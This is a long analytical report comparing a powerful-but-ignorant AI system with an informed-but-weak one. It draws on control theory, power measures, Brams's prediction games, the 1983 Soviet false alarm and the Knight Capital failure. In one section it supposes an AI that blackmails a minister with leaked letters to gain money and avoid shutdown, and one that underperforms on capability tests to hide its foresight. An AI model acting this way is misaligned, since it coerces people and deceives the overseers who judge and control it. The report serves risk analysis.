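# Power versus knowledge in AI threat models: is a powerful but ignorant system or an informed but weak one the greater risk?

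## The two systems and the terms needed to compare them

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and with which abilities. A bank's threat model might describe a clerk who forges a customer's signature to move money out of an account. In AI safety, the possible culprit is an AI system, and the relevant abilities include power over the world and knowledge of it. A system can have much of one and little of the other, and it is not obvious which imbalance poses the greater risk.

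This report compares two hypothetical systems. The first runs a country's factories and drones. It can switch a production line from tractors to explosives and send aircraft anywhere within range without anyone's approval. Its only information about the country comes from a few blurred cameras and a stock count that arrives a day late. The second system reads every document and message in the same country, from cabinet minutes to shopping lists, as soon as somebody writes them. It controls no machine, bank account or weapon. It can send text, but it can affect anything else only if a person reads the text and acts on it.

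The factory system is powerful but ignorant, and the reading system is informed but weak. The extreme versions would be a system with omnipotence but not omniscience and one with omniscience but not omnipotence. Any system anyone could build lies between the extremes of both power and knowledge.

### Power and direct power

Power here means the ability to change the world, measured by both how many outcomes a system can bring about and how large they are. Counting outcomes is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* entry describes an agent that could move a feather into any of infinitely many positions but could not move a heavy boulder. That agent could bring about infinitely many outcomes and still not be omnipotent. Similarly, an image generator can produce more distinct pictures than anyone could count, while a dam's controller may have only two settings, open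 and shut, but can flood a valley with one of them.

The same entry defines power as ability plus opportunity. A program that can write working malware has the ability to break into other computers, but on a machine without a network connection it lacks the power to do so. A system's power therefore depends partly on its setting. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) measure an AI agent's "efficacy" in a similar way. They grade how much the agent can change its environment, from observation only to comprehensive impact, and whether that environment is a simulation, the real world reached through human intermediaries, or the physical world reached directly. The two grades combine into a score from 0 to 5. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. Comprehensive impact scores 3 in a simulation, 4 through human intermediaries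 and 5 in the physical world.

One of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples compares a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with a program that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The trading program has direct power, meaning power it can use without a person's cooperation, through machines, accounts, weapons or permissions that it controls. The adviser needs a client to agree. Calling the reading system weak means that it has little direct power. The definition should leave open how much the system could bring about through its readers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores do settle that question in a way, because an agent always scores exactly one point lower for acting through people instead of directly. They present the scores as rough guides and allow that the weights may need adjusting, and the one-point difference is not based on any measurement.

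A more mathematical candidate does badly on the factory system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention "empowerment", a quantity that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005: an agent's capacity to influence, through its actions, what its own sensors will later register. Formally it is the largest amount of information that can pass from the actions $A$ to the later sensor readings $S'$,

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

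Suppose the factory system has three sensors, each with four distinguishable readings. There are $4^3 = 64$ possible combinations of readings, so the system's empowerment cannot exceed $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, whether it commands one drone or ten thousand. The sensors would detect hardly any of the destruction. Empowerment combines power and knowledge in a single measure, which may be fine for other purposes but does not help distinguish them.

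### Data, knowledge and skill

On the knowledge scale, "knows" can mean several things. Information access is the data a system can observe or look up. For example, a program connected to a hospital's archive might have access to every scan from the past ten years. Skill is how well a system reasons and plans with the information and resources it has. A chess program is very skilled but has access only to the board. "Intelligence" sometimes means skill and sometimes also includes knowledge and influence, which makes it hard to state the dispute over whether power matters more than intelligence.

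Knowledge requires both access and skill. It consists of true beliefs that a system can act on. For example, a navigation program that correctly believes a bridge is closed can send the driver another way. The traditional philosophical analysis, described at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, also requires the believer to be justified in holding the belief. A threat model can mostly leave out justification, because the right password opens an account whether the intruder worked it out or guessed it. A belief also doesn't have to be a state of mind like a person's. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel remark that a robot can find its way around a room without having humanlike beliefs about it.

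A system can hold data without understanding them. Suppose one ministry's files record an order for an industrial chemical, and another ministry's files record that the only plant using that chemical closed last year. The reading system has both files, but neither mentions the other, so it can suspect that somebody is diverting the chemical only if it puts the two together. A billion messages form about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs, and far more groups of three, so a system has to choose what to compare, and choosing well takes skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* entry describes a similar issue in theology. Aquinas held that God sees all things together and does not deduce one truth from another, while the philosopher Mavrodes conjectured that all of God's knowledge is inferential. Machines have to make inferences, as in Mavrodes's account, and they can fail to make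 them.

A fair comparison also requires the two systems to be equally skilled. If the reading system reasons brilliantly and the factory system cannot plan an hour ahead, any judgment about which is the greater risk will partly reflect their difference in skill.

### What a system can fail to know

"Ignorant" is also too coarse a word, because a system can lack different kinds of knowledge. If the factory system is about to demolish a warehouse, it may not know that people are asleep inside, which is ignorance of the present situation. Or it may know that the building is empty and that a gas main runs under the street, but not that the blast will crack the main, which is ignorance of the consequences of its actions. Or it may know all of this but not that the town wanted to keep the warehouse, which is ignorance of what people want.

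Better cameras would reveal the people sleeping, but they would help little with the gas main, which requires a model of how shocks travel through soil, and they would not show what the townspeople want. The reading system has an advantage in learning what people want, because people write about it a great deal. It would still have to predict consequences, though, and some limits on prediction would remain however many documents it read.

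An AI's ignorance of what people want is particularly hard for an overseer to catch. In *Superintelligence 15*, notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Grace (2014) considers an AI that describes its plans and waits for consent before acting. The description has to be short, so it can cover only a small part of the future the plan would bring about. If the AI is wrong about people's values and does not know how, it cannot tell which details to mention. The overseer may then approve a summary that leaves out a detail that would have changed the answer.

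From outside, this kind of ignorance can look the same as misalignment. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what the people responsible for it want. Suppose a program for cutting hospital waiting times deletes patients from the list. It may have lacked the information that people cared about the patients and not just the list, or it may have had that information and still had a short list as its goal. More data might fix the ignorance but would not change the goal. So the reading system could know exactly what everyone in the country wants and still be misaligned, and the factory system could share its owners' goals and still demolish the wrong building.

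### Familiar systems on the two scales

Everyday examples fill all four combinations of high and low power and knowledge.

| | Little knowledge | Much knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Great direct power | An automated gun that fires at any warm, moving shape | An AI agent with access to someone's mail, files and bank account |
| Little direct power | A thermostat | A chatbot that can only reply in text |

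A thermostat measures only temperature and controls only a switch. The gun can kill but cannot distinguish a soldier from a cow. The chatbot has learnt from a huge amount of text but can only write replies. The agent's place in the table depends on the scale considered, because it is powerful and well informed within one person's affairs but neither on the scale of a country.

A system can also change cells without any internal change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same underlying model may have a very different profile depending on its environment and the tools people attach to it. The chatbot becomes the agent when it is connected to a mailbox and a bank account. The powerful but ignorant system and the informed but weak one lie on the other diagonal, which runs from the gun to the chatbot. A vastly more powerful gun resembles the factory system, and a chatbot given every private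 message in the country becomes the reading system.

### Where the words come from

The terms omnipotence and omniscience come from theology, where they are central attributes of God, along with perfect goodness. Some writers apply all three to AI, and Barta does so as an explicit argument from analogy. Uyar's *ASI as the New God* (2024) has a table that pairs divine attributes with those of a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. Omniscience is paired with access to information, and omnipotence with "computational supremacy". By the definitions above, computational supremacy is mostly skill, and a system can have any amount of skill with nothing to control. Skill is easily mistaken for power. Uyar's everyday example of a narrowly omnipotent machine is the pocket calculator, whose answers nobody checks. In the chapter that Grace summarises,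 Bostrom uses the calculator as an example of a narrow oracle, which is close to the opposite of an omnipotent machine.

An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page credits the name to Bostrom, as does the EA Forum's *Oracle AI* page, though it adds "apparently". People were discussing the idea by 2008, when the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised it in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He said in the comments that he returned to it every year or so because Bostrom thought it might be important. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses the idea at length. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) describes an oracle as a design that aims to restrain a potentially dangerous AI by letting it do nothing but answer questions.

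Even so, an oracle acts through its advice, which one of Yudkowsky's commenters called its actuator. The term "oracle" describes a restriction on output and implies nothing about knowledge. A calculator, for example, is an oracle that can do arithmetic but has no information about anything else. The reading system is roughly an oracle with access to nearly all information, though it is a little freer because it can send text that nobody asked for.

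The literature usually considers one half of the comparison at a time. Writers on oracles tend to assume that the AI has a lot of knowledge and skill, and ask what happens when its direct power is reduced. They compare the oracle with what Bostrom calls a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, or a sovereign, which pursues objectives on its own. They seldom include a powerful machine that knows very little. *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a 2016 LessWrong page edited by Yudkowsky, covers both omnipotence and omniscience, but it imagines a single AI acquiring both at once. If the AI would do harm on suddenly knowing every fact and being able to bring about any outcome, Yudkowsky treats that as a bug in the design, however unlikely the event. Because the test grants power and knowledge together, it gives no way to rank them. Theology comes a little closer to comparing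 the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on omniscience, Nagasawa suggests that a perfect being might not know all truths if knowing them all would reduce its power or its goodness.

### Why both extremes are idealisations

Philosophers have trouble making sense of unlimited power even for God, since no being could bring about a shapeless cube. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on omnipotence therefore settles on a comparative sense, in which a being is omnipotent if no being could exceed its overall power. In this sense, a stronger agent need not be able to do everything a weaker one can. The factory system could have more power overall even if its drones could never bring about a minister's resignation and the reading system could do so with one letter.

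Omniscience is more clearly defined, as knowing every true proposition. A system with access to every document in a country would fall well short of that, because people don't write down most of what they think. Philosophers also dispute whether even an omniscient being would know what free people are going to do. Enormous skill would not be enough either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* imagines an AI that matches ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies, and notes that it would still not be omniscient. Uyar makes a similar point about power, saying that a superintelligence cannot have an unlimited amount of it.

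The low ends of the scales also cause problems. Without any sensors, the factory system could not tell whether its orders had any effect, and it would be closer to an earthquake than to an agent. Without any output, the reading system would fall under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's heading of observation only, with an efficacy of 0, and would threaten nobody until someone gave it a channel. The pure cases also overlap, since an omnipotent system could presumably make itself better sensors, and an omniscient one would know which sentence would move each reader. The comparison requires each system to have at least a little of both power and knowledge, so the factory system keeps its few blurred cameras and the reading system keeps its line of text.

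## What information and action are worth, alone and against an opponent

### One right option among 1,024

Suppose gas is leaking under a town, and one of 1,024 valves will stop it. Each of the other valves cuts off the heating in somebody's house. A system that has to stop the leak starts with no idea which valve is the right one. Every bit of knowledge, meaning the true answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question, halves the number of candidates, so $b$ bits leave $1024/2^b$ of them. If the system can turn $k$ valves, it stops the leak with probability

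$$P=\min\left(1,\ \frac{k\cdot 2^{b}}{1024}\right),$$

where $b$ runs from 0 to 10.

With ten bits and one turn, the system stops the leak without cutting off anyone's heating. With no bits and 1,024 turns, it stops the leak but cuts off heating to 1,023 houses. Five bits and 32 turns also stop the leak, but 31 houses lose heating. With ten bits and no turns, the system can identify the right valve but can't close it, so the gas keeps leaking. The reading system is in this position until a plumber reads its message and turns the valve, which makes $k$ equal to 1.

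For stopping the leak, one more bit of information helps as much as doubling the number of turns, but the formula leaves out the cold houses. If each wrong valve also had one chance in a thousand of setting off an explosion, turning all of them would cause at least one explosion with probability $1-0.999^{1023}\approx 0.64$. The system would do about half as much damage if it could tell when the leak had stopped, because on average it would reach the right valve about halfway through. But it would need information from a gas sensor to do that.

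As the number of options grows, trying each one also becomes impractical much sooner than asking questions to narrow them down. If one valve in a trillion is the right one, about 40 yes-or-no answers can identify it, while a system with no answers might have to turn all trillion. People guarding against an intruder can often limit the number of tries, too. If a cash machine keeps the card after three wrong codes, a thief who knows nothing about the four-digit code has 3 chances in 10,000 of guessing it, however fast he types. Seeing the first two digits would raise his chances to 3 in 100.

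A system with no knowledge still has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each turn, so here it can make up for its ignorance by taking more turns, though most of the resulting harm falls on other people. Knowledge can reduce the number of turns a system needs, but only to one, so a system with no turns has no chance, however much it knows.

### How far information can improve control

Most control tasks, such as keeping a car in its lane or a room near 20 degrees, are not searches for one right answer. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a general limit on how much information can help with tasks like these.

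They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a system is in state $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a dial equally likely to stand at any of 1,024 positions has 10 bits. To control something, on this view, is at least to take it from a wide range of possible states $X$ to a narrow range $X'$, and so to achieve a reduction $\Delta H = H(X)-H(X')$. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is

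$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\ \le\ \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}+I(X;C).$$

The left side is the reduction that a controller achieves when it looks before it acts (closed-loop control). The first term on the right is the largest reduction that a controller can achieve without looking (open-loop control). Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give the hand brake as an example of open-loop control, since it works the same way whatever the car is doing. The last term, $I(X;C)$, is the number of bits that the controller $C$ has gathered about the state. Each bit it gathers can therefore add at most one bit of control.

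Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a single bit that a controller can flip or leave alone. A dial with 1,024 positions works the same way. Suppose a system has to bring the dial to zero and can only turn it by a chosen number of steps. If it can't see the dial, it makes no progress, because turning an unknown position by 300 steps gives another unknown position. If it learns $b$ bits about the dial's position, at least $10-b$ bits of uncertainty remain, so it needs all ten. If the system also has a reset button that sends the dial to zero from any position, it needs no information about where the dial is.

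How much a system has to know therefore depends on which actions it can take. A reset button takes many starting states to one final state, and much destruction works the same way, at least when the result is described coarsely. Enough explosive turns a hospital, a school or an empty barn into rubble, and whoever sets it off needn't know which one it was. Building a hospital is more like turning the dial. The factory system's ignorance would thus limit what it could build much more than what it could destroy.

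The theorem gives only an upper limit, and a controller may use its information badly. Suppose a room's temperature varies around the target, and the thermometer's errors vary just as much. The reading then carries half a bit of information. A controller that corrects by the full reading replaces the room's original error with the thermometer's, leaving the variance unchanged. A more skilled controller with the same thermometer and heater corrects by half the reading, which halves the variance and so reduces the temperature's entropy by exactly half a bit. Touchette and Lloyd's general rule is to correct by the fraction $P/(P+N)$ of the reading, where $P$ is the variance of the state and $N$ that of the noise.

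Some systems need constant watching. Touchette and Lloyd consider a chaotic equation in which small differences grow, on average, by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$ at each step. If the available actions cannot stop this growth, a controller must gain at least $\lambda$ bits per step from measurement to keep its uncertainty from growing. If the differences double every day, for example, the controller needs at least one new bit a day, and a stock count that arrives a day late has lost one bit of precision.

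Entropy is limited as a guide to danger because it does not depend on how much an outcome matters. One bit can settle whether a bedside lamp is on or whether a missile has left its silo. Touchette and Lloyd themselves call limiting entropy a prerequisite for control, not the whole of it. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to general convex cost functions, which can, for instance, weight large errors more than in proportion to their size.

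### Measuring power by what an agent can achieve

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their formula is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the agent's present state, and $R$ is a goal, written as a reward for each possible state. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward the agent would collect from $s$ onwards if it followed the best possible plan. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not control where it starts, so the formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being there. $\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}$ is an average over goals drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and the fraction in front turns the total into a kind of average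 reward per step.

Suppose every state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, it gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With $n$ such states its POWER is $n/(n+1)$, or about 0.999 for 1,024 states.

That figure holds only if the agent knows what is behind each door. Turner and colleagues study optimal plans, which require full knowledge of the environment, though they relax the assumption of optimality in an appendix. Suppose instead that the doors are unlabeled and lock behind the agent. An ignorant agent with a thousand doors can do no better than pick one at random, so its expected reward is 1/2. An agent that has only one door and knows what is behind it also has an expected reward of 1/2. Neither is better off than an agent stuck in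 the dead end. The ignorant agent did better with the valves only because it could try again.

Empowerment, the measure based on an agent's own sensor readings, deliberately includes knowledge as part of power. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) want the measure to capture both an agent's control over its surroundings and its ability to sense that control.

Even with perfect sensors, an agent can have high empowerment and still be unable to achieve anything it wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, imagine a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In one setting, she has a board of seven switches that affect none of these goals. She can flip one switch or none at each step, so she has $8^3=512$ possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment.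 In the other setting, the switches don't work but she can reach whichever goal she has, and her empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. An assistant that tried to maximise her empowerment would therefore choose the first setting, even though the switches don't help her reach any goal.

In another of their examples, a machine offers two outcomes, say tea and coffee, and delivers the one a person asks for nine times out of ten. Then somebody swaps the wires. She has as much influence over the machine as before, because it responds to her requests just as reliably, but if she keeps asking for the drink she wants, she gets it only one time in ten. If she learned of the swap, which is one bit of knowledge, she could ask for the opposite drink and again get what she wanted nine times out of ten.

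### An opponent who knows that you know

A person, unlike a valve, might change their behaviour because somebody has identified them. The political scientist Steven Brams studied what knowledge and power are worth against an opponent who takes them into account. In a 1982 paper he defined omniscience as the ability to predict the other player's choice, and omnipotence as the ability to keep moving after the other player has to stop. Both definitions are much weaker than the theological ones. *Superior Beings* (Brams 2007, first published in 1983) applies such definitions to games between a person and a being like God. Brams insists that the book is not scientific, since nobody could test it, but the mathematics does not require the superior player to be divine.

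In these games, two players each have two strategies and rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). There are 78 essentially different games of this kind. In 57 of them, called conflict games, the players disagree about which outcome is best.

Chicken is the best known of the conflict games. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. We call the one who can predict the other's choice the forecaster, and the other the driver. The forecaster's rank comes first in each pair.

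| | Driver swerves | Driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster swerves** | (3, 3) | (2, 4) |
| **Forecaster goes straight** | (4, 2) | (1, 1) |

Suppose the driver knows about the forecaster's ability. If he swerves, the forecaster will have foreseen it and will go straight, leaving him with 2. If he goes straight, the forecaster will have foreseen that and will swerve to avoid a crash, giving him 4. So the driver goes straight, and the forecaster gets 2 despite foreseeing his choice. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes it as God losing at Chicken.

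A driver facing an ordinary opponent would have to tear off his steering wheel and wave it out of the window to get the same advantage. Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment* that a commitment works only if the other side can observe it and nobody can reverse it. Against a forecaster, the driver can leave the wheel on, because the forecaster observes the decision itself. But the driver must know that the forecaster can do this. If he thinks his opponent is ordinary, he may well swerve, and then the forecaster goes straight and gets 4.

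The forecaster does not have to be perfect. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, work out how accurate predictions must be to change the other player's choice. By their method, the driver expects $4p+1(1-p)$ from going straight and $2p+3(1-p)$ from swerving, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster is right and the ranks are treated as real values. Going straight is better whenever $p$ is above 1/2. This threshold makes the paradox look easier to produce than it is, because a crash is usually much more than one step worse than losing face. If the driver values a crash at −100 instead of 1, he should go straight only if $p$ is above 103/105, or about 98 per cent. A person who only suspects that an AI predicts people well would therefore be unwise to count on it to give way.

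Chicken is also unusual. Brams's *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* lists it as one of only six games in which the omniscient player gets a worse outcome than his opponent, who gets his best. In two more games, the opponent still does better but gets his second-best outcome.

In other games, a player benefits from having a reputation for prediction. In one such game, a worker can work or slack, and a manager can trust him or check on him. The worker's rank comes first.

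| | Manager trusts | Manager checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker works** | (3, 4) | (2, 1) |
| **Worker slacks** | (4, 2) | (1, 3) |

If the manager can predict the worker's choice and the worker knows it, the worker gets 1 by slacking, because the manager will check, and 3 by working, because the manager will trust. The worker therefore works, and the manager gets 4. Brams and Kilgour analyse a game with the same ranking of payoffs, but without the office story. They find eight games in which sufficiently good predictions, known to the other side, produce an outcome that is at least second best for both players but is unstable in ordinary game theory.

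Foresight deters bad behaviour only if the predictor's best reply would hurt the other player, and this is the important difference between these games. The manager's best reply to slacking is a check, which hurts the worker, but the forecaster's best reply to a driver who goes straight is to get out of his way.

Brams and Kilgour apply one of the eight games to Iran and Israel before the nuclear agreement of 2015. In their ranking, Iran does better by developing a weapon whatever Israel does, so the usual prediction is that Iran develops one and Israel attacks. But if Israel can predict Iran's choice with probability above 3/4, Iran does better by not developing a weapon. This is weak evidence that Israeli intelligence, known to Iran, prevented a war, because Brams and Kilgour ranked the outcomes after the event, knowing the result.

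### Being able to go on moving

Brams's definition of omnipotence requires games that continue after the opening choices. The players start at one of the four outcomes. Either player can then switch strategy, and after that they take turns. A player has moving power if they can keep switching when the other player must eventually stop.

In the office example, the worker slacks because he is trusted. The manager then starts checking, the worker goes back to work, the manager stops checking, and the cycle repeats, because each player gains from every move he makes. If the manager can keep this up for longer, the worker eventually has to stop on one of his turns. He can stop while he is working and trusted, which gives him 3, or while he is slacking and being checked, which gives him 1. He prefers the first, and the manager gets 4. If the worker can keep going longer, the manager has to choose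 between trusting a worker who is slacking, which gives him 2, and checking one who is working, which gives him 1. He chooses to trust, and the worker gets 4.

In this game, moving power and prediction are worth the same to each player, because either ability gets him his best outcome. A manager who predicts well doesn't need stamina, and vice versa.

Staying power is the ability to delay one's opening choice until the other player has chosen. This initially puts a player in the same position as a perfect forecaster, who also chooses knowing what the other will do. But the game continues after the opening choices, so a player with staying power who dislikes the result may be able to change it. Brams also considers threat power, which comes from repeated play. A player accepts an outcome that is bad for both sides now so that the other will believe his threats later.

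An appendix to Brams's *Superior Beings* divides the 57 conflict games into 26 in which at least one of these kinds of power is effective and 31 in which none is. Brams notes that in seven of the 31, the players end at (3, 3) regardless. He concludes that powerlessness is more the rule than the exception for a superior being.

That should not reassure anyone about the factory system. The 57 games are a list of possible rankings, not a sample of real conflicts, so Chicken counts no more than a game that has never come up in practice. More importantly, all of Brams's kinds of power affect only who moves when and for how long, while direct power usually lets a system change the outcomes themselves.

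If the forecaster is in a tank, for example, a collision wrecks the driver's car but only scratches the tank, so the forecaster would rather go straight whatever the driver does. The driver knows this and swerves. The forecaster gets 4 whether or not it can predict the driver's choice, and whether or not the driver knows it can. In Chicken at least, enough direct power removes both the need for knowledge and the disadvantage of being known to have it.

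### Brams's resolution and Jordan's objection

Brams resolves the paradox without a tank by letting the players move again. Suppose the driver has gone straight and the forecaster has swerved, so the driver gets 4 and the forecaster 2. If the forecaster now turns back into the driver's path, both get 1. The driver then does better to swerve, which gives him 2 and the forecaster 4. The driver can foresee this too, so his best move is to swerve before the forecaster turns back, which gives both of them 3.

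Once they are there, neither has a reason to leave. If the driver went straight again, the forecaster would go straight too, and the driver would have to back down and end up with 2. Brams calls this a nonmyopic equilibrium, an outcome that players who look ahead will not leave.

The forecaster does better under the new rules because it can act again, not because it knows more. Speed matters too, because the forecaster gets 4 instead of 3 if it turns back before the driver has corrected himself. A textbook chapter from Macmillan Learning stresses that results under these rules depend heavily on such details, including where play starts and who has which kind of power.

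Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, in which each player chooses once and the choices settle the outcome. He adds that other divine attributes can also put a player at a disadvantage. But he thinks omniscience can sometimes help. When players each try to do what is best for the others, they can all end up worse off, like two friends who go to a restaurant neither likes because each thinks the other wants to. An omniscient player would avoid this mistake.

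Jordan seems to be right about the game as originally described. Adding moves shows that the forecaster does better in a different game with the same payoff table, not that it wins at Chicken. Which game is relevant depends on the conflict, particularly on what happens at (1, 1). Brams's resolution works because the players can enter the worst outcome and leave it again, or at least threaten to. Two governments can do that if the worst outcome is a trade war, but two drivers can't if it is a collision at full speed. Jordan's objection therefore gets stronger as the worst outcome becomes harder to reverse.

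### When the opponent is an AI

Each player in Brams's games has two actions that matter to the other. The reading system can only send text, so to play Chicken it would have to find such actions through its readers. It might threaten to send a minister's private letters to the newspapers unless he gives it a bank account. If he refuses and it sends them, he loses his job and his successor switches the system off, which is the equivalent of the crash in Chicken. If he gives in, the system gets its account. If he refuses and it backs down, he keeps both his job and the money.

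By the paradox, the minister should refuse, because the system has read everything he has written and so will foresee that he means it and drop the demand. This reasoning depends on several assumptions, some of which hold better than others between people and an AI.

The opponent must know that the system can predict him. According to a review of Brams's book in Open Magazine, game theory may not be able to model a fully omniscient being, because the theory normally assumes common knowledge: each player knows the other's preferences and strategies, knows that the other knows them, and so on. People can learn something about an AI's abilities by testing it. But a system that expected to be in the forecaster's position would gain by hiding its foresight, while one in the manager's position would gain by revealing it. A misaligned system that expected a confrontation would have a reason to do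 badly on tests of how well it predicts people.

The minister also has to know how the system ranks the outcomes. If it doesn't mind being switched off, it loses little by going ahead, and the game is not Chicken. People often know roughly what other people fear, but they may be guessing when it comes to an AI whose goals might differ from what its developers intended.

Fourny (2014) models the limiting case of common knowledge, in which every player predicts every other, they all know this, and each knows as much about the game as an omniscient observer would. That might one day describe two programs that can read each other's code, but it fits poorly when one side knows much more about the other, as with a machine that has read a minister's letters.

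Commitment can favour either side. The minister gains only if he would in fact hold firm, since a good forecaster will also foresee him backing down. People cannot bluff such an opponent, so they would do better with arrangements that remove the choice in advance, such as a law that voids any payment made under a threat.

The AI may be able to commit itself too. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* says it is plausible that advanced AI systems will be able to make credible conditional commitments, such as promising to cooperate if and only if the other side does. That would help in games where both sides want the same outcome. In games like Chicken, where they want different outcomes, the post warns of commitment races, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does. If the reading system could show that it would publish the letters whatever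 it foresaw, the minister would face an opponent that could not back down, and the system's foresight would no longer put it at a disadvantage.

The paradox also assumes a single play, but everyday dealings with an AI usually involve many. A system that talks to thousands of officials plays thousands of games, and if it always backs down when they stand firm, they will learn to stand firm. Taking the ranks as values again, it could lose 1 by accepting one crash, then gain 2 in every later game in which an official gives way. This is Brams's threat power, and it makes a forecaster much harder to exploit. It works only if the system is still running after the crash, because a reputation for standing firm is useless if the minister's successor switches the system off.

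## Power without enough information: harm by mistake

A powerful system can cause a catastrophe without an opponent, and without a goal that anyone would object to, simply by being wrong. The factory system does this on a small scale when it flattens a warehouse with people asleep inside. The argument that the same could happen on a large scale has four premises:

1. The system can act on a large scale without anyone's approval.
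2. It misjudges the situation, the consequences of its actions or what people want.
3. It acts before anyone corrects it.
4. Nobody can undo some of the damage.

The argument needs all four. A broken thermostat may misjudge the temperature all winter, but it can only make one house cold. A bank's computer can pay a salary into the wrong account in a fraction of a second, but the bank can usually get the money back.

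A system that acts often will sometimes misjudge things. An agent that gets 999 of 1,000 actions right and takes 10,000 a day makes about ten mistakes a day. But ignorance doesn't have to lead to mistakes. If the factory system knows how blurred its cameras are, it can wait until someone has walked through the warehouse. It becomes dangerous when it overestimates what it knows or has a reason not to wait.

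### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the system's computers identified it as the launch of one US missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was responsible for reporting launches to his superiors. He recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

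Petrov had information that the computers did not use. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, although the protocol required him to rely on the computer readouts. He also found the alert suspiciously clear, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that one could have passed them all in those conditions. A real first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, not five. He reported a malfunction, though thirty years later he put the odds that the alert was false at 50-50. After 23 minutes nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right.

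Even a good detector is usually wrong when it sounds the alarm if what it detects is rare enough. Let $p$ be the chance of an attack on a given night and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a night without one. If the detector never misses an attack, an alarm is real with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

With the invented figures $p=1/100{,}000$ and $f=1/1{,}000$, an alarm from one detector has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a second detector has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, an alarm from both has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. A system connected to only one detector can't check its alarm against another.

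Petrov probably did not save the world single-handedly. The BBC describes retaliation as the Soviet protocol, but Soviet forces at the time were designed to absorb a first strike before retaliating. Several command centres stood between Petrov and the political leadership, and any of them could have recognised the alarm as false. Even if they had all believed it, the leadership would most likely have issued only a preliminary command to prepare the forces for retaliation, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

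In their place, a system with launch authority would have started a nuclear war within minutes if its rule was to fire whenever the computers confirmed a missile strike, and done nothing if its rule was to wait for explosions. It would have had the same information about the sky in both cases. The Soviet Union could wait because some of its missiles and submarines would have survived an attack. A government that expected to lose its whole arsenal in half an hour would be under pressure to choose the faster rule. So in 1983 the Soviet forces probably would not have acted before someone corrected the error, but with a different design they could have. The designers of the satellites were already proud that a computer, instead of a person, assessed the signals.

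### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, began buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered. Because the program was already trading, there was no time to wait for better information. The SEC, which regulates the American stock markets, traces the failure step by step in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

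Knight's program took customers' orders, divided them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares bought and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 they installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When customers' orders reached that server on 1 August, the switch started Power Peg, which could no longer count the shares bought and so did not stop when an order was filled.

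Within about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

The program never received the information that its trades had already filled the orders, although another part of Knight's system had recorded it. A single bit for each order, filled or not filled, would have been enough if the program had used it properly. A company can therefore have the necessary knowledge and still be harmed by an ignorant machine, if that knowledge doesn't reach the part of the system that has the direct power to act.

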